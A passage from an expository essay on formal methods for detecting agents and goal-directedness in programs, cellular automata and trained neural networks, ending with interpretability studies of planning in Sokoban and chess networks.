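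The first assumption rules out some ordinary situations. If a robot assistant and a human share a utility function, the procedure merges them into one agent. A value learner would still find the right utility, but the merging would matter if it needed to identify the human. If Ann's choice affects only Bob's utility and Bob's choice affects only Ann's, the procedure can miss a decision. In Kenton and colleagues' example of this, it labels one player's decision and utility as chance variables.

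### Agents that adapt only when something remakes them

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. Its thermostat will carry on as before, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding it. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because it would change only if somebody retrained it. They admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

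In a comment on the forum post, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show that identifying agents is hard than to show how to do it. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that evolution in other surroundings would have given people another reflex. He therefore traced the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution", much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant, and hoped to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. He thought humans would probably qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he called these thoughts half-developed.

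Whether a detector can find an agent depends on where the environment program starts. No experiment will reveal one in a finished thermostat if the program starts there. If the program starts with the first ants, the detector can find the adaptation, but it has to rerun their evolution after each intervention. A value learner would also need a way to handle that result, since few people want a machine to satisfy preferences it has attributed to evolution.

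In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that people can switch to a new policy after a single event, and that others take this into account. If so, treating decision rules as fixed within each round, as the repeated-game story does, would give the wrong graph.

The verdict can also depend on how the detector intervenes, as the planner mouse in the corridor shows. Suppose the detector edits the line of code that moves the mouse, so that "right" now moves it left. If the planner uses this line to work out where each move leads, it will adapt. If it has its own copy of the line, it will keep choosing "right" and walk away from the cheese, like the lookup-table mouse. Kenton and colleagues require interventions that the agent can respond to, so the detector should edit both copies. But to find the second copy, the detector must already know which code is the mouse's model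 of the world.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The procedure returns only yes or no, and its answer depends on which quantities someone has declared to be mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and then moves. The procedure finds no agent if the cheese's location is an ordinary variable, but finds one if the same model also has mechanism variables. Their own measure needs only ordinary variables and scores goal-directedness, which they describe in *Agency from a causal perspective* as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction.

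The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, asks how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than guessing does. For a utility function U, it considers every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. At each level, it takes the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and a degree of competence. The score of an actual policy π is

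MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|D| ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D, Pa_D is the set of variables that D's rule uses, |D| is the number of options at D, and the maximum is over all these most random policies π′. Logarithms are natural, so one bit is about 0.69.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without it. For a single decision, the most random policies give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures competence. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the cheese a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

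MEG and Kosoy's g both give a mouse that always succeeds in the five-cell corridor 4.75 bits when the cheese is in cell 3 and 2.75 bits when it is in cell 2. The second score is lower because the most random successful policy chooses with equal probability among the four sequences that reach the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. This avoids the problem Oesterheld had with u and 2u. If the formula fixed β at 1, the mouse that always goes to the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13 under one utility function and −0.018 under its double. They also prove that the score lies between 0, for random choices, and the sum of log |D| over all decisions, for a policy that is the only optimal one. Finally, they prove that the score is zero for any utility that the decisions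 can't affect, so the shadow's moves score zero when the mouse reaches the cheese.

The first property also holds for negative numbers, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random, which would fix this problem in the same way as Kosoy's g.

Another theorem limits how far into the future a detector has to check. If the decisions can affect T only through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for T. For example, an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow.

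### Computing the score

When the agent sees the whole state of its world, an algorithm can find the best β step by step. It works backwards from the last decision to compute the predicted policy for the current β, then changes β in proportion to the real policy's utility minus the predicted policy's. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.6 on average. Starting from random choices, which earn 0, the algorithm raises β until the predicted policy also earns 0.6. The fit between prediction and behaviour has only one peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a lower one.

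If the utility function is unknown, the detector takes the highest score over a class of possible utility functions. For "cheese or no cheese", there are effectively three utility functions: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function by a neural network and adjust its parameters together with β. This search can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

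They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and earns 10 at the top right, −10 on the cliff along the top row and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square upwards. In one experiment, policies moved randomly with probability ε at each step. In another, they used optimal policies and lengthened the goal region from one square to four.

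| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score with an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More random moves lower both scores, as they should. A longer goal region mostly lowers the score for the actual reward, because reaching the goal is then weaker evidence of trying to reach it. That score rises again slightly at four squares. The other score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior well.

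At ε = 0.1, a utility function that nobody intended explains the behaviour about ten times as well as the actual reward. This is probably because the network can make all stray moves about equally bad, which fits a policy that makes them about equally often. For value learning, this means the best-scoring goal may not be the true one. In the row for a goal of one square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This couldn't happen if the unknown-utility score were the true maximum over a class that contains the actual reward, so either the search missed the maximum or the network couldn't represent the reward well enough.

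MEG measures behaviour only in the situations that actually occur, so it gives the planner mouse and the lookup-table mouse the same score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the world. They suggest that scoring behaviour under interventions might fix this, but leave it to future work.

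### Somebody has to choose the variables

Both methods start from a list of variables, and the results can change with the list. Kenton and colleagues give an example whose variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three listed, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness. Each answer makes sense for its own list, but a value learner would draw different conclusions from each about what the designer wants.

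Even the number of agents can change with the causal graph's level of detail. In actor–critic learning, an actor chooses actions using a critic's predictions of reward. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents, but a coarser graph, which is also accurate, contains one. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected that changing the level of detail would not affect whether a graph contains any agents at all, but had no results to support this.

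With MEG, a careless list of targets can make almost anything look like an agent, because every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a utility function that rewards exactly its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the list, whereas Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal. But if the list also omits what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal and don't conclude from it that the system has none.

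The list of interventions matters too. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) defines a causal system as random variables together with a stated set of allowed interventions. Nothing in the system may affect the behaviour of whoever intervenes. A detector that runs a program from outside can meet this condition, but if its list has no intervention on the ice, it can't find out whether the mouse would respond to one. Leventov went further and argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its variable. This objection is stronger for the physical world than for programs, since a detector can edit any line of a program's code.

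A program with a time limit is easy to turn into a causal graph, using one variable for each bit of memory at each step. A program with 100 bits that runs for 1,000 steps gives 100,100 variables, counting the starting state. Each bit's rule comes from the program's fixed instructions, and editing one rule doesn't change any other, so there are no arrows between mechanisms. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* therefore finds no agents, even if the program simulates a mouse. MEG has the opposite problem. If the targets are a bit's inputs and a later copy of the bit, every deterministic rule gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, even the instruction "copy this bit".

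To find the mouse, the detector has to construct variables such as "the mouse's position" from the bits. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that can be measured and changed, and where no value of one rules out a value of another. In a program that stores the mouse's position m and the cheese's position c as 5m + c, the two positions pass this test, since adding 5 to the stored number moves the mouse without moving the cheese. But many useless variables also pass, and there are as many possible variables as there are functions of the memory state. Choosing variables for raw code therefore involves much of the original search for candidates. If somebody supplies a shortlist of 100 variables, there are only 9,900 ways to pick one as the decision and another as the target.

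In response to the complaint that nobody had explained how to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables, Everitt said that repeated games supply the division. Suppose the mouse remembers the first round when it chooses a rule for the second. The cheese probability q then affects the second rule through what happened in the first round. If the modeller removes the events of the first round from the graph and merges the two rounds, an arrow from Ũ to D̃ remains. This works when the rounds are marked, but in raw code a detector first has to recognise that two stretches of a computation are rounds of the same game, with the same mouse in both.

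Everitt values the experiment mainly because somebody could run it in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise even when nobody does. He told Leventov that the main value of the work isn't "a magical algorithm that lists all the agents in your environment", which he considered impossible for now.

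## Restricting the search to finite automata and cellular automata

Causal models shorten the search only after someone has chosen the variables. Limiting memory also shortens the search. If the candidate and its surroundings are both finite-state machines, a detector can list everything they can do together.

### A hundred joint states

The five-cell corridor has 25 states, one for each combination of mouse and cheese positions. Suppose that the mouse eats the cheese whenever it reaches it, and new cheese then appears two cells to the right, wrapping around from cell 4 to cell 0. The mouse's controller senses only whether the mouse has just eaten and whether it is at an end of the corridor, not where the cheese is. The controller has four states: heading right, heading left, resting before heading right and resting before heading left. It makes the mouse patrol from end to end and rest for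 one step after each meal.

The controller has 4 states and the world has 25, which makes 100 joint states. Nothing is random, so each joint state has exactly one successor. The run must therefore repeat a joint state within 100 steps, and from then on it repeats the same loop forever. If the mouse starts in cell 0, heading right, with the cheese in cell 2, the loop takes 21 steps and the mouse eats five times in each loop.

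The detector can compare this with the best achievable result. The cheese appears in cells 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0 in turn, and the distances between them add up to 12, so no mouse can eat five times in fewer than 12 steps. For a mouse that picks one of its three moves at random at each step, the detector finds the average waiting times by solving linear equations.

| Controller | Steps for five meals |
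|---|---|
| Best achievable | 12 |
| Patrol without rests (2 states) | 16 |
| Patrol with rests (4 states) | 21 |
| Random moves | 90 on average |

The patrol does much better than chance, but it isn't the best controller of its size. Another one with four states and the same sensors achieves 12. It goes right until it eats at the end of the corridor, left until the next meal, right until the next, left until the next, and then starts again. It takes the shortest route to cheese it can't see, because the cheese always follows the same circuit. In this world its performance is the same as that of a mouse that sees the cheese and plans.

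There are about 3.5 × 10¹¹ four-state controllers with these sensors and moves. A computer running a billion steps per second could test them all in less than a day, so the detector could calculate Kosoy's g exactly with these controllers as the baseline. The questions about endless runs, such as whether agents keep appearing, also become decidable if the detector can recognise an agent from the joint states, because it only has to examine the loop and the steps leading into it.

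### Large registers and infinite grids

A controller with an n-bit register has 2ⁿ states. In the example, a 2-bit register gives 100 joint states, a 32-bit register gives about 107 billion, and a 64-bit register gives 4.6 × 10²⁰. A 64-bit counter that adds 1 a billion times per second takes about 585 years to return to its starting value. The detector's question is still decidable, but for a program with n bits of memory it is the problem of whether the program ever reaches a given piece of code, which is PSPACE-complete.

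Cellular automata have the same difficulty. In John Conway's Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Because each cell is either alive or dead, even a 10-by-10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

The Game of Life on an infinite grid is Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program. Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy published a proof in 1982 that uses streams of gliders as signals. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Collisions between gliders act as logic gates. A starting pattern with finitely many live cells can therefore run the polynomial search that starts the planner mouse if it succeeds, so detection is undecidable again. It is also undecidable in Oesterheld's formalism when the infinite world follows these rules.

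A time limit makes the question decidable again, even on the infinite grid. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a cell's state after T steps depends on at most (2T + 1)² cells.

### Reading beliefs into a machine

The performance test needs somebody to supply the goal. A different approach is to ask whether the machine's states can represent beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define an interpretation as a model of a hidden world together with a map ψ that assigns a probability distribution over hidden states to each state of the machine. The interpretation is consistent if these distributions change as Bayes' theorem requires. When input s takes the machine from state y to state y′, this means

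ψ(h′ | y′) = P(h′, s | y) / P(s | y)

Here h′ is the next hidden state, and the model and the distribution ψ(y) determine the probabilities on the right.

One of their examples is a counter that adds 1 for each head and subtracts 1 for each tail. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing, where the first lands heads 75% of the time and the second 25%. If both coins were equally likely at the start, a count of k stands for odds of 3ᵏ to 1 in favour of the first. A count of 2 gives the first coin a probability of 90%, and a tail then lowers it to 75%, as Bayes' theorem requires.

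But the same counter fits a pair of coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. The odds are then 9ᵏ to 1, and a count of 2 means almost 99% confidence. Virgo and colleagues stress that the machine's internal dynamics can't determine which interpretation is right. They leave open whether wider facts could, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

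The interpretation doesn't depend on the machine's actual surroundings, so the beliefs can be consistent but wrong. Consistency also doesn't restrict how the machine responds to inputs it supposedly considers impossible. Another of their examples has three states, which we can read as "cheese on the left", "cheese on the right" and "don't know". If the cheese never moves in the model and its smell always comes from the correct side, a smell from the right has probability zero in the "left" state. Bayes' theorem then doesn't define an updated belief, and the definition allows any next state, even a random one.

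For finite machines, the definition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, which makes it fragile. If every input can take every state to every other state, even with a one-in-a-trillion chance of each transition, then every state must represent the same posterior. Only trivial interpretations remain, in which the beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar definitions exist for approximate inference, and these might tolerate small errors. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) describes a version in which a belief is only a set of possible hidden states, without probabilities. This version also generally allows many interpretations of one system.

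### Adding a goal

A machine that only updates beliefs is not an agent, so Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and rewards. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which actions affect a hidden state, sensors give only partial information about that state, and rewards depend on the state and the action. A machine counts as solving a POMDP if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about the hidden state and it always outputs the best action for its current belief. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The machine does not have to receive the rewards, because they are part of the interpretation.

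Their example, from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik, has two hidden states, two actions and two sensor readings. The machine's state is a number m, interpreted as the probability of the first hidden state, and it takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. At m = 0, the first sensor reading changes m to 0.25, as Bayes' theorem requires. The printed rewards seem to have the wrong sign. With those numbers, always taking action 1 would earn about −0.92 per step in the long run, while the machine earns at most −1.5. Its choices make more sense if the numbers are costs to minimise, as the title of Sondik's paper suggests.

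A detector based on this definition would take a machine and look for a POMDP that it solves. Checking one proposed POMDP is much easier than finding one. The belief condition requires checking at most 400 equations for a deterministic controller with four states and four sensor readings and a model with 25 hidden states. The optimality condition is harder to check, because the best plan may pass through beliefs that the machine never holds. An algorithm can calculate the value of each action to any accuracy, so it will eventually detect a suboptimal action, but it may never confirm that two actions are equally good. Unlike the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, this definition does not depend on how the machine came to exist, so a finished thermostat can qualify.

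Ignoring internal states makes interpretations even easier to find. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret only a system's behaviour. They attribute to it an imagined environment that sometimes sends a success signal, which the system can't see. The interpretation fits if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. Every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. For every deterministic policy, there is also an environment that makes it the only optimal policy, because a single different move rules out success for ever. For example, the patrolling mouse can be interpreted as "believing" that any departure from its patrol would make success impossible. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

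McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognising agents by special features of their behaviour. It rules out testing whether behaviour is optimal for some goal and some beliefs, because all behaviour passes, but it leaves open criteria that also penalise complexity, such as Kosoy's. They accept that their framework can't yet rank interpretations, and suspect that limits on an agent's abilities will provide a way to do so.

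Such limits also create problems. A driver with no memory who needs to take the second of two identical exits always fails with a fixed rule, but succeeds a quarter of the time by tossing a coin at each exit. In a version of this problem, McGregor and colleagues find that no interpretation of the best policy has beliefs that update as their theory otherwise guarantees.

Even without limits, the attributed beliefs can differ from those of a sensible observer. Suppose a system needs only one success. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9, but the system doesn't find out whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, but only action B can bring a success if it failed. The best second action is therefore B. A detector that infers beliefs from this behaviour might conclude that the system is convinced its first step failed, although it probably succeeded.

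### Patterns that move through a grid

These interpretations all start with a machine whose inputs and outputs are already labeled. A glider in the Game of Life has no such labels, and as it moves it soon consists of entirely different cells. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) therefore represents an entity as a pattern that specifies the values of some cells at some times, where the set of cells can change from step to step. A separate criterion is needed to determine which patterns count as entities.

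Biehl and Polani define a perception by grouping all surroundings that have the same effect on an entity's future. For example, the next state of a 3-by-3 block in the Game of Life depends on the 16 cells around it, which have 65,536 possible states. These surrounding cells can affect only the block's eight outer cells, because the middle cell touches none of them, so they can produce at most 256 results. Biehl and Polani regard their definition as close to a formal version of what the cognitive scientist Randall Beer called the glider's "cognitive domain" in 2014.

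By Biehl and Polani's definition, an entity acts if another entity could occupy the same cells in the same surroundings and differ from it one step later. A patrolling mouse in cell 2 meets this condition because it could be heading left or right, and its surroundings would be the same either way. But random events can also meet the condition. Biehl and Polani rely on the entity criterion, or a future definition of goal-directedness, to exclude them, so their definitions aren't yet a test for agents.

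One possible entity criterion is integration. In an earlier paper, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, argue that a representation of agents must allow for metabolism, movement and counterfactual variation, and they propose integrated patterns as its building blocks. In the version that Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, applies to small Markov chains, the detector divides a pattern into parts in every possible way and calculates

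log₂ [ P(whole pattern) / product of P(part) ]

for each division. The pattern is an entity if the smallest result is above zero, so that its parts always occur together more often than they would by chance.

This criterion can join things that a value learner needs to separate. If the mouse is equally likely to be in any of the five cells, the pattern "mouse in cell 3, shadow in cell 3" has probability 1/5, compared with 1/25 if the two were independent. The ratio of these probabilities is 5, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the criterion treats the mouse and its shadow as one entity. The calculation also grows very fast. A 3-by-3 grid over three time steps has 27 cell values, which can be divided into parts in about 5.5 × 10²⁰ ways. At a billion divisions per second, testing them all for that one pattern would take about 17,000 years.

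### Boundaries from integrated information

Integrated information theory, which originated as a theory of consciousness, defines a measure, Φ, of how much cutting a system at its weakest point changes its structure of causes and effects. In 2017, William Marshall and colleagues proposed that an autonomous system's boundary encloses the set of parts with the highest Φ. Φ depends on what the parts would do in other states, so it uses more than the correlations in one run.

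Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, tested this idea on a model with three binary units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. They varied the strength of the connection from the motor back to the sensor. When the connection was weak, all three units together had the highest Φ, so the boundary included the environment. When it was strong, the sensor and motor alone had the highest Φ. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary moved back and forth as the units changed state.

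They took this movement as a sign of agency and defined

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole, and the angle brackets are averages over time. If ΔΦ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, A is 0.1. If it stays at 0.1, A is zero.

Aguilera and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to evolve controllers that kept an agent in the lighter of two squares. They ran it with 100 agents over 5,000 generations at each of 36 strengths of the connections with the environment. Most of the 20 best agents at each strength had an A of zero, except at a strength of about 1. They suggest that the task is possible but difficult at that strength, so an agent has to combine information over time, whereas with stronger connections it can simply react. A detector that required A to be above zero would therefore miss most of the successful agents. If it used the highest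 Φ to locate an agent, it would also need a rule for boundaries that change from one step to the next.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings. Once we know the values of these variables, learning about one side tells us nothing more about the other. For an agent, the blanket would consist of its sensors and actuators.

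Timing matters in this definition. In some work on the free energy principle, a theory that describes living things as performing approximate inference, the blanket only has to separate inside from outside at each moment. Virgo and colleagues point out that the outside may then still influence the inside directly. For example, two variables could start as independent fair coin tosses and swap values at every step. They are independent at every moment, so even an empty blanket separates them, but each one completely determines the other's next value. A better test is whether the outside helps to predict the inside's next state once we know the blanket and the inside's current state.

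This test can also find too many blankets. If a deterministic program always starts in the same state and keeps a clock, the time determines every other variable, so any set that contains the clock passes as a blanket. To avoid this, the detector has to vary the starting state or intervene, as it does with causal models. Real boundaries also leak a little information, so the detector needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too strict, agents that interact closely may merge into one.

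In 2025, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead published an algorithm that looks for blankets that move. It uses observations of many small components to label each one as part of an object's inside, boundary or surroundings. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow an object that travels or exchanges matter with its environment. In their simulations, it correctly labelled the components of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a chaotic system of three equations) and a simulated cell. A burning fuse has a moving boundary but isn't an agent in any ordinary sense, so a detector would still have to test each object the algorithm finds against a criterion for agency.

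## Searching a learned world model

A world model learned from data is usually a neural network, which is also a finite machine. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this through a fixed number of layers. Each step takes the same amount of work for every input, so questions about finitely many steps are decidable. If the network's memory is fixed, questions about endless runs are also decidable in principle, but the memory can have too many possible states to check one by one. One small network that plays a puzzle game carries 12,288 numbers from each step to the next, which at 32 bits per number gives 2^393,216 possible states.

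Finding the candidates is harder in a network than in ordinary code. A program's code often shows where the mouse's part begins and what goes in and out of it. In a network, nothing marks where one computation ends and another begins, because every layer does the same kind of arithmetic and a computation can spread over thousands of numbers that other computations can also use.

### From a world model to a utility function

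*Finding Goals in the World Model*, written in a 2022 training programme under Wentworth, proposes a way to search such a network for a person's goals. It simplifies Kosoy's PreDCA and assumes a machine like EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of its game and searches that model for good moves. The machine serves one person, the operator, and the proposal has four stages:

1. Train the world model, judging it only by how well it predicts observations. Its internal states, called latent states, represent states of the world.
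2. Meanwhile, run an "Agentometer" on the model. This looks for computations that score highly on a measure like Kosoy's g, and a classifier picks out those that may be the operator. The result is a probability distribution over the operator's policies.
3. Run a "Utiliscope", which turns this into a distribution over utility functions. Each utility function assigns a value to a sequence of latent states, and it gets more weight if it is simple and the operator serves it well.
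4. Once the utility function is good enough, attach a module that searches for actions whose predicted results have high utility.

The proposal is meant to work for irrational people because lowering g accounts for a mistake more simply than adding an exception to the utility function. This is plausible for occasional mistakes but fails for systematic ones, like those of the mouse that always stops one cell short of the cheese.

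The toy implementation used a few possible utility functions, policies and environments, and an agent that was already separate from its world. The post reports no results from it. The implementation could test whether the method infers a utility function, but not whether it finds an agent inside a network.

That search is the unsolved step. The post says the key difficulty is identifying computations in the world model and replacing them with others, and that it is "currently unclear, even in principle" how to identify them all. The detector has to replace computations because g compares the operator's policy with random ones. To score the mouse, it has to use the model to predict what would happen if the mouse always went left. In code, it can swap one function for another. But a network may go straight from "mouse in cell 2, cheese in cell 4" to "mouse in cell 3" without representing the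 mouse's move, leaving nothing to swap. The post notes that the bridge transform solves this in theory. It also suggests changing the network's architecture or training so that the network has to represent agents identifiably, but doesn't explain how.

A working Agentometer might find chess programs, evolution or even thermometers whose scores are higher and goals simpler than the operator's, so the classifier would have to be very reliable. The Agentometer would also have to run its candidates to work out what they do in many situations. According to the post, it would simulate many agents with different abilities and goals, some of which might try to gain influence. Any learned shortcuts that made the Agentometer faster might contain agents too.

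By the end, the writers came to see unintended agents inside the trained parts as the main problem with the approach. They also came to doubt that advanced AI would have this architecture, and expected a powerful search process to develop inside a single trained network instead.

### Whether success requires a planner

The Agentometer can find an agent only if the network contains one. A network that predicts the mouse perfectly may plan as the mouse does, or it may store the right answer for each case. The agent structure problem is the similar question of whether a system that acts and reliably achieves goals must contain a world model and a search process.

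Wentworth thinks that systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contain a search process and a world model. He defines the search process as a component that accepts many different goals and returns plans for them. It needn't list all the possible actions, but it may exchange only goals, plans and queries to the world model with the rest of the system. The world model takes in observations and answers those queries. A theorem that only shows that a system behaves as if it had these components would not count as a solution.

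A lookup table is the obvious counterexample, because with a row for every history of observations, it can match any successful policy for a given number of steps. But if the mouse could see the cheese in any of five cells at each of ten steps, a full table would have about 12 million rows, and each further step would multiply that by about five.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* therefore suggests limiting the length of a policy's description. The limit can't be shorter than an actual agent, or no remaining policy would perform well. The hoped-for theorem has the form

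S(π) ≥ f(t, d, ℓ)

where S(π) measures how much agent structure policy π has, t is how long it has run, d is how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and ℓ is the limit on its length. For a perfect agent S is 1, and for a lookup table it is about 0. Ideally, f would approach 1 as t grows, d shrinks to zero and ℓ falls towards the length of an actual agent. Altair's project did not define S, so this isn't yet a conjecture that anyone could prove.

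Limiting a policy's length is not enough to find planners if the environments are too simple. In mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end, and it is shorter than any planner. The project's remedy is to test policies in a more varied set of environments, which also helps to rule out finite tables.

Speed may be another useful filter. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a computer that sends out robots every day and copies the most successful ones, which makes it hard to locate any world model or planning. The same computer could learn to predict how well designs will do and search for the best predicted ones. This version has a clear world model and search process, but the only reason to build it is that it improves faster. Alex Flint, who described the agent without a separate world model, thought it would be very interesting to prove that the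 most efficient version of that agent must separate modelling from planning.

The structural question stays undecidable even for successful systems, as the lookup-table mouse with a background search showed. But Wentworth asks only for a conclusion that is very likely to hold, so rare exceptions like the mouse would not refute him. He also argues that a disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, because it has to rule out every framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof needs only one.

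### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Experiments on trained networks can show whether planning develops in practice. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search algorithm. The network has three layers, which it runs through three times before each move. Each layer has 32 numbers for each square of the 8-by-8 board.

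They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about squares, such as "the next box to leave this square will go left". To test this, they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. A probe that read only the 32 numbers for one square predicted such facts far better than a probe that read the board itself. The predictions also improved when the network had to wait five steps before its first move, which is what we would expect if the network was refining a plan.

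A probe may read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then added the probes' weights to the network's internal numbers so that those numbers represented the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

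| Layer changed | Player's route | Random numbers | Box's route | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random numbers, but the probes' weights did better on average in every case. This is good evidence that the represented plans affect the moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mostly examples of a decoded plan changing after it ran into an obstacle.

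Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan without probes in another network of the same type. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as "path channels", which show where the player or a box will go. Erasing the values these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

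Taufeeque and colleagues also read from the weights how the network builds a plan. Some weights start paths at the boxes and the targets. Others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it, and when two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Using this explanation, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable and let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

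This algorithm fits Wentworth's description of an agent only loosely. The weights that extend a path also encode where each move leads, so they are part of both the search and the world model. The numbers in the path channels represent both the plan and its value. A detector that required separate components might therefore miss this planner.

The network's goal also differs slightly from its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for each step, but the path channels don't record the length of a path. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues could use this to make it take the longer of two routes. A value learner that inferred a penalty on every step from the network's usual behaviour would get its goal wrong.

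### Plans that don't determine the move

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead without any outside search. They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its internal numbers for one square into a run on the original position. Copying the numbers for the square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move.

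Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but didn't in its final output. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Most of the solutions began with a sacrifice or another forcing move, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues altered its internal numbers to make it favour safety less, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

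A detector could therefore correctly locate a planner and still mispredict the system's behavior. If the network were a model of a person, a value learner that found both parts would still have to decide whether the person wants what the planning part recommends or what the cautious part does instead.

### Language models

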